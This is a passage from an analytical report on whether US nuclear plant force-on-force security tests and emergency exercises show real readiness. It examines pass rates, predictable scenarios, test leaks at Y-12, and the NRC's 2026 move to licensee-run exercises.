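| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The guards therefore lost eight times in eight years. In 2012, too, only one plant lost, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. That fits most of these years, because one failure among the 18 sites tested is 6 percent and two are 11 percent, assuming they happened at different sites.

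The NRC rated all eight defeats green, the least serious of its four colour ratings. Once a licensee corrects a green security finding, the NRC takes no further action. A minor lapse in paperwork controls can therefore get the same rating as a mock attack in which the guards lost every component they were supposed to protect.

### The record of emergency exercises

The most useful national result for accident exercises is the finding in King's 2026 paper that no licensee's drill and exercise score fell below 90 percent from 2015 to 2024. The NRC posts each plant's scores online every quarter, but the emergency preparedness chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC prepared for an international safety treaty, explains what the scores measure without giving an industry average. King's result would fit a typical score of either 91 or 99 percent, though 91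 percent would mean nine times as many errors.

National results for the offsite authorities are also hard to find. FEMA's programme page links to reports on individual exercises and to annual reports for 2021 and 2022, but gives no yearly count of findings. Two years would be too short anyway to show whether counties are getting better.

The inspector general who oversees FEMA reviewed its work in fiscal years 2018 to 2021 and concluded that FEMA had done enough to keep making its periodic determinations of reasonable assurance, HSToday reported. This is evidence that FEMA was doing its job, but it is little evidence of how well the counties performed.

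Outsiders can therefore read about a particular county's exercise but cannot easily compare it with exercises elsewhere in the country, whereas force-on-force results have the opposite problem.

### Why do nearly all plants pass?

The simplest explanation is that the plants improved, and good evidence supports it. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required plants to defend against more attackers and a larger vehicle bomb. For GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2006, auditors visited four sites and found that all four had added cameras, barriers and bullet-resistant posts, expanded guard training, and raised the minimum number of guards on duty. The NRC told the auditors that other plants had taken similar steps, though NRC inspectors still found changes that did not meet the requirements.

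The mock attackers also became more capable. In the 1990s licensees used their own off-duty guards and even managers, who had no training in offensive tactics. Dedicated teams now play that role. In November 2000 the NRC stopped licensees from adding guards or barriers just for the test. The guards now win more often against better attackers, with less chance to prepare specially, so they have very probably improved.

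Other changes made the exercises easier to pass. When the NRC revised the design-basis threat in 2003, the commissioners left out two weapons that their staff had recommended including. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner thought the weapons were characteristic of an enemy state, which plants do not have to defend against, and another wanted to know whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to cope with them. The commissioners also reduced the weight of equipment each attacker could carry. The mock attackers are still stronger than in the 1990s, but weaker than the NRC's threat analysts proposed.

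The NRC also changed how it judged a defeat. From 1999 it considered what operators could do to save the core after the attackers had reached their target. This makes the test more realistic, but some of Orrik's 40 or so defeats might not count under such an approach. The NRC also cut the exercises it leads from three per inspection to two. If guards have a 10 percent chance of losing each exercise, that change alone lowers the chance of at least one defeat per inspection from 27 percent to 19 percent.

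The effect of familiarity is harder to assess. By the end of 2025 the NRC had almost finished its seventh three-year cycle of tests, so many guards have faced this kind of mock attack before. Repeated practice can teach them to fight better or just to expect a certain kind of attack, and we can't tell which from the pass rates.

In 2026, the NRC staff said that the exercises expose weaknesses that written plans don't reveal, although such weaknesses had become less common. For example, inspectors had advised licensees on how guards could move and identify targets without shooting each other. This statement is the best evidence that the tests are still demanding, but the staff gave no figures for how often weaknesses appear. It therefore shows that the exercises remain useful but doesn't establish how hard they are to pass.

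Changes in inspection can also make the record look better. The NRC's security inspections of all kinds produced 64 findings in 2025, 48 percent fewer than in 2024, although the number of inspections fell only from 180 to 162. The NRC attributes much of the decrease to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but it also cites its own shift towards "more risk-informed" inspection. In June 2025 it had told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a licensee performed poorly, so they may have missed some problems.

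A third possibility is that the measures are too coarse to separate a good plant from a very good one. Guards can earn an "effective" result whether they stop the attackers at the outer fence or a few steps from the first pump. A licensee's emergency score also stays green whether its staff make errors 1% or 10% of the time.

The NRC's older security indicators had a more basic fault because licensees reported on matters such as broken detectors and drug testing, which have little to do with whether guards can repel an attack. From 2001 to mid-2003, licensees reported no security problems through these indicators at any of the country's 104 reactors. GAO also described a plant where an inspector found a guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour, yet the NRC rated security there as meeting its objectives for the same period.

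Most of the fall in defeats since the 1990s is probably due to real improvement, because the attackers became stronger over the same years. The results since 2018 support a weaker conclusion, because with zero to two defeats a year, chance alone could explain all the variation. The outcome categories also would not show a gradual decline in readiness until guards began to lose equipment to the attackers.

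### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a plant's guards have a 30 percent chance of losing any one exercise, which would be a serious weakness. Their chance of winning both exercises in an inspection would still be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so almost half of plants this weak would finish with a clean record. The table gives the chance of a clean record for stronger and weaker plants.

| Chance of losing any one exercise | One exercise | Two exercises (one inspection) | Six exercises (three inspections) |
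|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2% |

After one inspection with two exercises, a plant with a 5 percent chance of losing each exercise is only about twice as likely to have a clean record as a plant with a 30 percent chance. At the weaker plant, the probability of a clean record doesn't fall below 5 percent until the ninth exercise. With inspections every three years, nine exercises take five inspections, spread over 12 years. After 2028 the NRC plans to observe only one exercise per inspection, run by the licensee, and nine exercises would then take 24 years. Over such a period the plant would replace many of its guards and probably revise its protective strategy, so the early wins would be weak evidence of how good its current defences are.

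The calculation also makes the tests look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that the exercises are independent. Both take place in the same week and test the same protective strategy. If the first attack fails because the mock attackers are performing poorly that week, the second may fail for the same reason.

The results are more informative about the industry as a whole. If the guards at all 18 sites tested in 2025 had a 30 percent chance of losing each exercise, they would lose about 10 of the 33 on average, and the probability of losing two or fewer would be below one in 1,000. The average site's chance of losing must therefore be well below 30 percent.

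A few plants can be weak even when the national average is good. If 15 of the 18 sites never lost and the other three had a 30 percent chance of losing each of their two exercises, there would be 1.8 defeats a year on average, close to the two in 2025. The total would be about the same if every site had a 6 percent chance of losing each exercise. The national figures are consistent with either case, although the first would require urgent work at three sites. The NRC could check its unpublished results for repeated defeats at the same plant, but eight defeats in eight years give even the NRC little evidence.

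Small numbers are less of a problem for emergency scores, because a licensee may have more than a hundred scored opportunities. If a licensee's staff would get only 85 percent of these right in the long run, they would have less than a one in 10 chance of scoring 90 percent or more over 120 independent opportunities. The score's weakness is that it depends mostly on drills that the licensee marks itself.

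### What happens in real emergencies?

Real emergencies would be the best check on the exercise results, but the published scores do not allow a direct comparison because the NRC combines a licensee's performance in real events, drills and exercises into one running score. If staff mishandled all three opportunities in a real emergency but got the other 117 right in drills, their score would still be 97.5 percent, well within the green band.

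NRC officials discussed one real event at the 1999 meeting. In 1993 an intruder drove onto the site at Three Mile Island, where the undamaged reactor was running. The company kept the reactor at steady power, partly because shutting it down in a controlled way would have meant sending staff out into the plant with the intruder still at large. NRC investigators later judged this the right decision, and an official said that the guards and the control room communicated well. That is encouraging, but the intruder turned out to have no bomb, and the officials did not discuss how quickly the staff classified the emergency and notified the state, which are the tasks that count most in a biennial exercise.

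No US plant has had a severe accident since the exercise system began in 1980, and no armed group has attacked one the way the mock attackers do. The system's main purpose is to protect the public when a reactor is releasing dangerous amounts of radiation, and no real event in the United States has tested whether it does. The absence of accidents is good evidence that plants prevent them well, but it is not evidence that a county could evacuate its residents in time.

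The closest thing to an outside test of the exercise results was the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power and three reactors melted down. US licensees had by then been holding evaluated exercises for three decades. A year after the accident, the NRC asked all of them to reassess whether they could communicate if a natural disaster cut off all their alternating-current power and the mobile phone network failed. It also asked whether they had enough staff for an emergency at several reactors at once, with the normal roads to the site unusable. The NRC did not finish reviewing the staffing assessments until March 2017. Years of good exercise results had not settled whether US plants could cope with these conditions, although the NRC's request does not prove that they would have failed.

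## Do known and scripted scenarios weaken the test?

An exercise is much weaker evidence of how people would cope with a real emergency if they know what is coming, though they can still learn from it and it can still expose a broken radio or a bad map. Participants may know in advance when the exercise will take place, what will happen in it, what usually happens in exercises, and what the organizers will not simulate. Knowing any of these things can raise a score without making the public safer.

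| What participants know | How it can raise the score | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Staff reread procedures, repair equipment and put their best people on duty. | Unannounced exercises, or surprise tests of whether staff can reach their posts |
| The storyline | Players prepare for one particular event. | Keeping the details from the organization under test, or choosing them at the last moment |
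| The usual pattern | Players act on what normally comes next, not on the evidence in front of them. | Varying the order, speed and ending of events unpredictably |
| The limits | Players ignore dangers that they know the exercise will leave out. | A wider range of events, or separate tests of those left out |

### Knowing the date

In August 2002, New York's governor, George Pataki, announced a review of emergency preparedness around two nuclear plants, Indian Point in New York and Millstone in Connecticut. The consulting firm James Lee Witt Associates, whose head had run FEMA under President Clinton, carried it out. *Review of Emergency Preparedness of Areas Adjacent to Indian Point and Millstone* (2003) notes that the plants planned most exercises about a year ahead, which gave participants time to study their checklists, fix their equipment and prepare themselves mentally.

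Advance notice makes the most difference to how quickly people reach their posts. In 2001, an NRC inspector watched an unannounced communications test at Millstone. The licensee took about 80 minutes to find enough staff to start up its response centres, which should have been working within 60. During a real alert at Indian Point in February 2000, staff for the technical support centre were not in place until 90 minutes after the declaration, against a target of 60, and the centre was not fully staffed for almost three hours. Accounting for everyone on the site took 138 minutes instead of 30.

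Both plants nevertheless reported drill and exercise scores of about 90 percent or more over most of this period. The scores leave out how long staff take to arrive, so they may have been accurate, but anyone who read them as a general measure of readiness would have missed the problem.

Federal guidance at the time recommended that some exercises be unannounced, and that each organization plan for one to start between 6 pm and 6 am every six years. James Lee Witt Associates found no sign of an unannounced exercise at Indian Point since 1996 or at Millstone since 1997, and no federally evaluated exercise at either plant had started after 6 pm. The firm reported that county staff elsewhere could need three times as long for critical tasks outside working hours, though it based this figure on its own experience rather than a published measurement.

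A full exercise without notice would be hard to arrange, especially for counties that rely on volunteers. A surprise call-out is much easier. Staff travel to their posts, show that they can start work, and go home. This would test the part of the response that advance notice distorts most, without taking staff away from schools or hospitals for a day.

### Knowing the storyline

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapons components and stores enriched uranium for the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE tests the guards there, outside the NRC's programme. On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site's federal manager became suspicious and started an inquiry.

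*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2004) reports that two of the guards due to take part in a test had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was supposed to be secret, but a guard who had seen the simulations could have recognized from certain events which attack was starting, and so which target to defend. After the first attack, word of the other three attacks' order also reportedly spread among the lower ranks. The two guards denied that the simulations had affected what they did or told others to do. The inspectors still judged the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

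The simulations may have been too pessimistic, so the guards might have won even without seeing the attacks beforehand. DOE used live tests partly to check its simulations, and it wanted realistic data from this one for the site's security plan. Once the guards had seen the attacks, DOE could no longer use a surprising victory to judge whether the simulations were wrong.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s. Guards had allegedly learned which building the attackers would enter, what they wanted there, and whether they would create a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, the guards reportedly knew the number of attackers and had about three weeks to plan. Witnesses also described managers substituting stronger guards for weaker ones, extra armed guards on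 standby, and players tampering with the equipment that registers hits.

The inspectors found this testimony credible, but nobody could produce documents to support it. Two employees of the guard contractor named by witnesses denied leaking anything. They said that training, like the tests, concentrated on the site's most vulnerable areas, so a guard could mistake targeted training for a leak. A site ought to focus its training on its weakest areas, and its guards will then recognize much of what a good test contains. That could explain some of the allegations, but not how guards knew the number of attackers.

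Some of these problems are simple to fix. To stop the use of standby guards, the contractor's managers began taking a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions.

Y-12 had another leak in 2012. After intruders broke into the site on 28 July, DOE sent inspectors to examine its security. On the night of 29 August, one of them found a copy of the next day's written knowledge test in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reports that DOE's inspectors had emailed the test to a federal office and to the company that ran the site for an accuracy check, and that the company passed it to a manager at the guard contractor. From there it spread to captains, lieutenants and ordinary guards, with the answers attached.

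The guard contractor's staff said they had taken the document for a training aid, although its heading identified it as a test. The inspector general doubted this explanation but had no direct evidence that anyone meant to cheat. DOE rewrote the test before the guards took it, but it had learned of the leak only because an inspector happened to be riding in the vehicle where the leak came to light.

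Both cases show how details of a test can leak when the organization being tested helps prepare it, though neither shows that guards at commercial power plants have cheated. DOE sent the 2012 test to a contractor partly because federal officials at its sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to check it. Power plants have a similar weakness because some of the licensee's staff know the attack plan in advance.

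DOE responded to the 2012 leak by using emails that recipients could not forward, and on at least one occasion it checked test material in person. A regulator could go further by preparing several safe scenarios with the licensee and choosing one on the morning of the exercise. The licensee's planners would then know the possible scenarios, but even if these leaked, the guards would not know which one to expect.

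### Knowing the usual pattern

Participants can anticipate even a secret scenario if every exercise follows much the same plot. James Lee Witt Associates found that the accidents in Indian Point's exercises of 1996, 1998, 1999 and 2000 all moved up an emergency class roughly once an hour. Millstone's exercises had similar timing.

At 10:35 during the 2000 exercise, a Westchester County press officer announced at a briefing that the sirens had sounded at 10:39 and that an emergency message had gone out at 10:44. The consultants thought the officer was anticipating events or had seen the scenario. A more innocent explanation may be that officials had already agreed on a time for the sirens and the officer described the plan as if it had happened. Either way, the mistake would be dangerous in a real accident, because the sirens might fail after officials had told reporters that they had worked.

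A scenario that escalates at a steady pace can also hide slow staffing that a faster accident would expose. Suppose an alert begins at 9:00, a site area emergency at 10:00 and a general emergency at 11:00. A support centre that takes 90 minutes to open, as Indian Point's did in 2000, is ready at 10:30, half an hour before the most important decisions. If the plant reaches a general emergency at 9:30 instead, the control room has to manage for an hour without the centre's help.

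The NRC calls this problem preconditioning. Participants learn from past exercises what to expect, and respond to that instead of the evidence. On 29 June 2006 the agency's commissioners told their staff to work with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, to develop less predictable scenarios. They wanted the scenarios to include attacks on a plant, and radioactive releases ranging from almost nothing to very large. They also used the term "negative training", because practice can teach people the wrong habit.

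A joint NRC and FEMA working group then considered which rules to change. FEMA held meetings around the country, where people discussed questions such as whether an exercise could skip an emergency class. The NRC's new rule took effect on 23 December 2011, five and a half years after the commissioners' instruction.

In its explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2011), the NRC lists four features that appeared in almost all biennial exercises:

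- The emergency staff could not bring the accident under control before radiation escaped.
- The release began only after the licensee had declared a general emergency.
- The release stopped before the exercise ended.
- The emergency moved through the classes in order.

Participants could learn the wrong lessons from these features. Engineers might conclude that repairs never work in time. County officials might expect an alert and a site area emergency to give them hours of warning before they have to evacuate anyone. The NRC also considered the typical scenario unrealistic, because its timing and the way the containment building failed were both improbable.

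The pattern arose because planners designed each accident scenario around the tasks that evaluators needed to see. If engineers had repaired the reactor at 10:00, the counties would have had no reason to demonstrate an evacuation.

The NRC considered leaving the problem to voluntary programmes. After the attacks of 2001, all the licensees had promised to improve their drills, and the industry had written guidance for exercises that simulated an attack. But the NRC could not make licensees keep up voluntary improvements, and its old regulations gave it no direct way to require particular events in a scenario.

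Section IV.F.2.i of Appendix E now requires drill and exercise scenarios to give reasonable assurance that "anticipatory responses will not result from preconditioning of participants". The scenarios must include a wide range of releases and events, including hostile action.

### Does the required variety work?

The eight-year cycle of required elements makes exercises less predictable, but participants can still work out which elements remain. Suppose a site holds four exercises in a cycle, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, involves no significant release. Before the first exercise, a player who knows the rules would put the chance of no significant release at 25 percent. If every earlier exercise had a significant release, the chance rises to 33 percent for the second exercise, 50 percent for the third and 100 percent for the fourth.

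Under the old pattern, the same player could have been almost sure of a large release every time. The rule has therefore created doubt early in each cycle. Some certainty can return near the end, but many players will not keep count, and a licensee can include more than one exercise without a release. On balance, the rule is a clear improvement.

The rule doesn't address other patterns, so a site could cover every required element in four exercises that all start at 8:00 on a weekday and finish in the afternoon. The rule also doesn't say how to measure anticipation, and the grading can reward it. A shift manager who guesses that a general emergency is coming and has the form ready will look fast. Evaluators can use the 15-minute limits to penalize late action, but not to tell whether a fast response came from good judgment or a lucky guess.

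Evaluators could record every action that participants take before they have the information to justify it. A county that repeatedly prepares its evacuation message before the plant's condition calls for one may be showing good foresight or following the script. Evaluators could tell which by occasionally having the simulated plant recover at that point. The NRC could also let licensees cover some of the required elements in smaller drills. Evaluated exercises could then use randomly drawn scenarios, with repeats allowed, so that participants could no longer predict the next scenario by elimination.

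### Knowing what will not happen

A varied set of scenarios can still leave out the events that would cause the most trouble. Federal planning guidance allows for a release as little as half an hour after an accident starts. In the records James Lee Witt Associates examined, no full-scale exercise at Indian Point had a release sooner than about three and a half hours after the start. The plant's own risk analysis included hundreds of possible accidents, but its exercises used only a narrow range of them.

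The September 2002 exercise also did little to make officials deal with shadow evacuation, in which people outside the official evacuation area leave anyway and add to the traffic. The consultants did not see shadow evacuation discussed at any of the county emergency centres. Westchester County planned to send pupils home at the usual time from schools outside the evacuation zone. Less than an hour after the pupils would have got home, officials advised some of those areas to evacuate. The exercise did not show what would have happened to children whose parents were still at work.

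The consultants concluded that the response system around Indian Point could not protect people from an unacceptable dose of radiation, especially if a release was faster or larger than in the usual exercise. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2003), FEMA disagreed with some points in the consultants' draft but thought several others worth considering, while the NRC said that the draft gave "undue weight" to a terrorist attack. The NRC's objection does not apply to the complaint about speed, because the half-hour figure comes from federal guidance on accidents. Eight years later, the NRC described typical scenarios as predictable and unrealistic.

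Japan had held national nuclear drills for years before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. In 2012 an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded that these drills had not prepared people for a severe accident or for a nuclear accident combined with another disaster. The drills had grown larger and become a formality, which the commission described as drilling for the sake of drilling. Some participants never properly learned how to use the government's system for predicting where radiation would spread.

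Officials sometimes avoided a realistic scenario because they feared it would alarm the public. In 2010, Niigata Prefecture wanted to rehearse an earthquake and a nuclear accident together, three years after an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant there. Japan's nuclear safety agency warned that the scenario could cause anxiety, and the prefecture replaced the earthquake with heavy snow. About four months after the drill, an earthquake and tsunami disabled Fukushima Daiichi.

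Better drills would not have stopped the tsunami, but they might have improved the response. A separate government inquiry found that the operators on duty had no practical experience running the isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system at the first reactor to melt down. Japan's drills were weak because organizers would imagine only a limited range of accidents, and keeping the scenario secret would not have fixed that.

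Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, created in 2012, grades the drills that plant operators hold. The operators now commonly keep the scenario from the players. However, the regulator publishes its grading criteria, so companies can still prepare for the marks. The criteria cover matters such as how well a plant keeps the regulator informed, so a better grade may reflect better reporting more than a better ability to control an accident.

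### A ceiling on the mock attackers

The NRC's staff plan to put new limits on force-on-force exercises. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which they sent to the commissioners on 3 February, describes two such limits. The staff presented both for information and did not ask the commissioners to vote.

The first is a method for scoring the difficulty of each attack. The design-basis threat gives the attackers a range of capabilities, and the method would cap how many of those capabilities a single scenario could use. The nuclear industry is developing the method, and the Nuclear Energy Institute planned to submit a version in February 2026. NRC staff would evaluate it before adopting it. DOE already uses a similar method, which a working group of a joint committee of federal nuclear security agencies recommended adapting.

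The staff argue that a cap would keep scenarios realistic and reasonable for a private guard force. Intelligence about likely attackers would help determine which capabilities a scenario included. But they admit that people may think the exercises no longer test the full design-basis threat.

In an invented version of the method, each capability is worth one to four points, and an attack may total no more than 10. Guards who have already identified capabilities worth nine points would know that the attackers have at most one point left. Real attackers would have no such limit. The guards could exploit the limit even if they knew nothing about the particular scenario, and the companies that employ them are helping to write the method.

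Scoring difficulty is still a good idea. At present, one plant may lose to a very demanding attack while another beats an easy one, and the results do not show how hard each attack was. Publishing the average difficulty would make the national pass rate easier to interpret. But the NRC could score attacks without capping their difficulty. The staff's paper describes a maximum and no minimum, although an attack that is too easy also gives a misleading result. If the NRC adopts a cap, it should at least set a minimum too and not tell the guards how many points each capability is worth.

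Under the second change, mock attackers would stop using certain tactics that are hard to simulate. The staff say these tactics give the two sides unfair chances to engage each other and that dropping them would save time now spent on unrealistic simulations. The nuclear industry supports the change and adds that the tactics have led to indeterminate results. Inspectors would look for the corresponding weaknesses in other security inspections.

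Dropping a tactic is reasonable where simulating it is so artificial that the result means nothing. Unfairness is a weaker reason, because real attackers would look for an unfair advantage. If a tactic is dropped, inspectors would lose the chance to find weaknesses that written plans do not reveal. Guards may also practise less against tactics they know they will never face in a test. The NRC could reduce that risk with small, separate trials of these tactics, and the results need not count towards whether a whole exercise succeeded.

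Force-on-force exercises must by law simulate the design-basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The staff say this will continue. Compliance is harder to verify if the industry writes the upper limit on the simulated attacks and the public cannot see which attacks that limit excludes.

### Why use a script at all?

Safety is the strongest reason to script mock attacks and announce them in advance. The reactor may be running during the exercise, with armed guards still protecting it. Controllers have to know where people will go and which actions players will only simulate. A surprise drill could lead someone to fire a real weapon or disturb the reactor.

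A script also lets dozens of organizations work together. Hospitals, schools, police forces and state laboratories cannot all take part unless they know the date in advance. Evaluators need to be in the right room when a decision is due so that they can record how well it went. Money matters too. A live test at Y-12 in 2003 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so organizers had good reason to make sure they learned what they wanted to know from each one.

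Poor results have consequences for licensees and counties, so it is fair for both to know which duties they must perform. Results are also easier to compare when counties face similar accidents. If scenarios were completely random, one county might face a minor leak and its neighbour a core meltdown, and it would be hard to tell from their marks which was better prepared.

Some tasks are so rare that staff will practise them only if an exercise is scripted to include them. According to the Federal Register, the NRC studied simulated attacks after 2001 and found that responding to them required skills missing from ordinary drills. Staff had to work from backup facilities, rescue large numbers of injured people and repair equipment in areas that the guards had not yet secured. An accident scenario chosen for its likelihood would seldom require these tasks.

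These arguments justify telling participants what they may have to do, but rarely require telling them when each event will occur or making every emergency end the same way. For example, a county can know that it must be able to evacuate a school without knowing whether the accident will make that necessary.

### What can a scripted exercise still prove?

Knowing the scenario in advance weakens a pass as evidence much more than it weakens a failure. Suppose half of all counties are ready for an accident and half are not. The pass rates in the first two rows below are invented, and the other two rows follow from them.

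| | Without foreknowledge | With foreknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ready counties that pass | 95% | 99% |
| Unready counties that pass | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that a county that passes is ready | 76% | 55% |
| Chance that a county that fails is unready | 93% | 95% |

Before the exercise, each county had a 50 percent chance of being ready. When a county knows the scenario in advance, a pass raises that only to 55 percent, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it. A failure is still strong evidence of a problem, because the county performed badly even with that help.

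Indian Point provides two examples. In 2000, evaluators interviewed staff at some schools in Rockland County and found nothing that needed correcting. Three other schools in the county had to carry out a drill, and all three failed to show that they could protect their pupils. Participants arrange such drills in advance, so the schools probably knew theirs was coming. In 2002, the state spent a week trying to fix its telephones before the September exercise, but the hotline between the emergency centres still malfunctioned, as it had in a practice run earlier that month.

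An exercise with a known date and a familiar scenario is therefore still useful for training. People can learn a procedure, meet the officials they would work with, and practise tasks they may never perform in a real emergency. Such an exercise is also a good way to find missing equipment, faulty instructions and people who do not know their duties, and regulators can safely act on the weaknesses it reveals.

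A scripted exercise with a known date cannot show that staff would arrive quickly at night, that a shift manager would recognize an unfamiliar accident, or that guards would beat an attacker whose plan they had not seen. Those conclusions need evidence from events that the participants could not predict. A regulator can get that evidence while disclosing most of the exercise. An unannounced call-out can test arrival times, and one undisclosed event in an otherwise scripted accident can test judgment.

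If a county's marks rise over the years, its staff may have improved or may only have learned the pattern of the exercises. The regulator could find out which by changing the pattern and seeing whether the marks fall.

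## Should the regulator or the plant run the test?

After 2028, nuclear plant owners will run the mock attacks that test their own guards, and the NRC will observe. The agency's commissioners decided this in April 2026, although their staff had not proposed it. The nuclear industry had asked for a very similar arrangement in the late 1990s.

### The tests that stopped in 1998

The NRC began holding mock attacks in 1982. From 1991 to 2001 it held them at each plant about once every eight years, under the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation programme. Lyman writes that the agency supplied the attackers and chose the attack scenarios. But *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, states that the NRC chose the targets while the industry staffed the attacking teams with police officers and with guards from the plant under test or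 other plants. By that account, even the tests that critics remember as independent relied on the industry for their attackers.

NRC managers ended the programme in the summer of 1998. The commissioners had no part in the original decision, according to a letter that the agency's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, sent to the American Jewish Congress the following January. David Orrik, who led the test teams, filed a formal dissent in August, and three colleagues from a regional office also objected.

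The Los Angeles Times made the dispute public on 3 November in *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants*, which quoted Orrik's warning that the NRC had no other counter-terrorism inspection. The next day the NRC called such reports misleading, because its ordinary security inspections continued and licensees still checked their own compliance. But confirming that a plant has the guards and fences in its security plan does not show whether they would stop an attack. The mock attacks had already exposed weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants.

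On 10 November Jackson ordered the tests to resume immediately, starting with the 11 plants the programme had not yet reached (NRC, 1998). The order also sped up a study of how the agency should test plants in future.

### Self-assessment and the 2005 law

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, wanted plants to run their own exercises while the NRC observed. An NRC task force recommended something similar, with drills every quarter and a larger exercise every two years. Over eight years, a plant would hold 32 drills and four exercises, compared with one evaluation under the existing programme. In a May 1999 letter, the NRC argued that guards would get more training and inspectors more opportunities to watch them.

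Orrik filed a second dissent in February 1999. An NRC index summarizes it as finding the recommendations "weak, noncommittal". Lyman quotes him as calling the plan "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping".

Orrik and the task force valued different things. Frequent practice probably makes guards better, and a single visit every eight years gives a regulator very little evidence. But guards could win all 32 drills against attacks the licensee chose without showing how they would handle an attack someone else planned.

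Lyman writes that the NRC was on course to adopt the industry's plan when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. Congress made the tests a legal requirement in 2005, largely through the efforts of Edward Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts.

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*) requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to conduct security evaluations, including force-on-force exercises, at least once every three years at each plant in the classes it selects. The Commission must also mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results, "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate". It must make sure that licensees correct material defects in their guards' performance, and it may suspend an evaluation that would compromise security at a time of heightened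 threat.

### A guard company that also supplied the attackers

When Congress passed that law, the NRC was already in a dispute over a conflict of interest. Trial exercises after 2001 had shown that the mock attackers did not always fight like a well-trained force, so in 2003 the agency's staff looked for a better team. Industry representatives opposed a single national team, partly because they feared it would become more skilled than the design-basis threat.

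The staff recommended an industry team anyway, because a team of NRC employees would have meant hiring 40 people, and the staff did not think they could do that by the October 2004 deadline. The chairman, Nils Diaz, and two commissioners approved the recommendation in December 2003, but told the staff to be ready to set up an NRC team if the industry team fell short.

NEI then hired Wackenhut, a security company whose guards protected about half of the country's nuclear plants. In July 2004 POGO, a watchdog group, called this a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut's attackers could go easy on the company's own guards, or try harder against a competitor's. NEI responded by promising, among other things, that the manager of the attacking team would report directly to the chief executive, according to an NRC letter from that year.

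Two official reviews followed in 2006. GAO observed three inspections and found that a lapse in protecting the plan for one mock attack might have helped the guards perform better. Such a lapse could happen with any contractor, but it showed how easily the guards could gain an advantage.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps, and that the NRC's inspectors seemed able to spot a compromised exercise. However, nobody could guarantee that the two sides of Wackenhut never exchanged attack plans. The promises were also voluntary, so the NRC had no authority to enforce them. The office criticized the NRC for sending NEI six months of inspection dates that NEI did not need.

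They also found that the staff's 2003 paper to the commissioners had left out a workable option. DOE had offered to supply both attackers and controllers. DOE would probably have hired them from a Wackenhut subsidiary, but one that did not guard any nuclear power plants.

### What the commissioners decided in 2026

By then the NRC had been reducing its part in the tests for more than a decade. In 2014 it cut the exercises it led from three to two and began observing exercises that licensees ran themselves. In 2018 the commissioners asked for a plan with one NRC-led exercise and closer inspection of one run by the licensee. They approved the plan in May 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, at the start of a new three-year cycle.

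NEI asked for more, and an NRC staff background paper lists its requests. In March 2025, NEI proposed that licensees write the scenarios for NRC-led exercises and the NRC approve them. In July, it asked the NRC to stop leading exercises. It repeated that request in September but said it could support licensee-written scenarios if the NRC refused.

On 3 February 2026 the NRC staff proposed something close to NEI's second choice. Inspectors would lead two exercises in one visit and stop observing the licensee's own exercise. If a licensee wished, the NRC would choose the target sets, the directions of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and the licensee would turn these into a scenario, a detailed mission narrative and a schedule for the controllers. The NRC would have to approve the result. The staff expected most or all licensees to choose this option.

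The staff defended the second exercise because a single attack may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one approach to the plant. If something distorts that attack, inspectors may have to return and start again, and three exercises did fall through in 2025.

In the Commission's memorandum of 2 April, the commissioners approved the larger role for licensees and the new way of describing outcomes, and told the staff to keep inspecting a licensee-run exercise as well. They also went beyond the options the staff had offered, ordering that the NRC observe only one exercise, conducted by the licensee, once the current cycle ends.

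| | Exercises led by the NRC in each three-year cycle | Does the NRC inspect a licensee-run exercise? | Who writes the scenarios for NRC-led exercises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | Two | Yes | The NRC |
| Rules that took effect in January 2026 | One | Yes, more closely | The NRC |
| Staff proposal, February 2026 | Two | No | The licensee, if it wishes, with NRC approval |
| Commission's decision, 2026–2028 | One | Yes | The licensee, if it wishes, with NRC approval |
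| Commission's decision, after 2028 | None | Yes, one | No NRC-led exercises |

The change in the last row is what the industry asked for in July 2025. It also affects all three of the NRC's safeguards against conflicts of interest: the attackers, the laser equipment and the scenarios. Licensees are already allowed to write the scenarios. The commissioners told the staff to consult outsiders about any problems with giving up the attackers and equipment that the NRC now provides. According to the staff's background paper, none of the three safeguards applies to the licensee-run exercises that the NRC observes today.

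Wackenhut's mock attackers sometimes faced guards who worked for another part of the company. After 2028, a licensee could employ the guards, supply the mock attackers and plan the attack.

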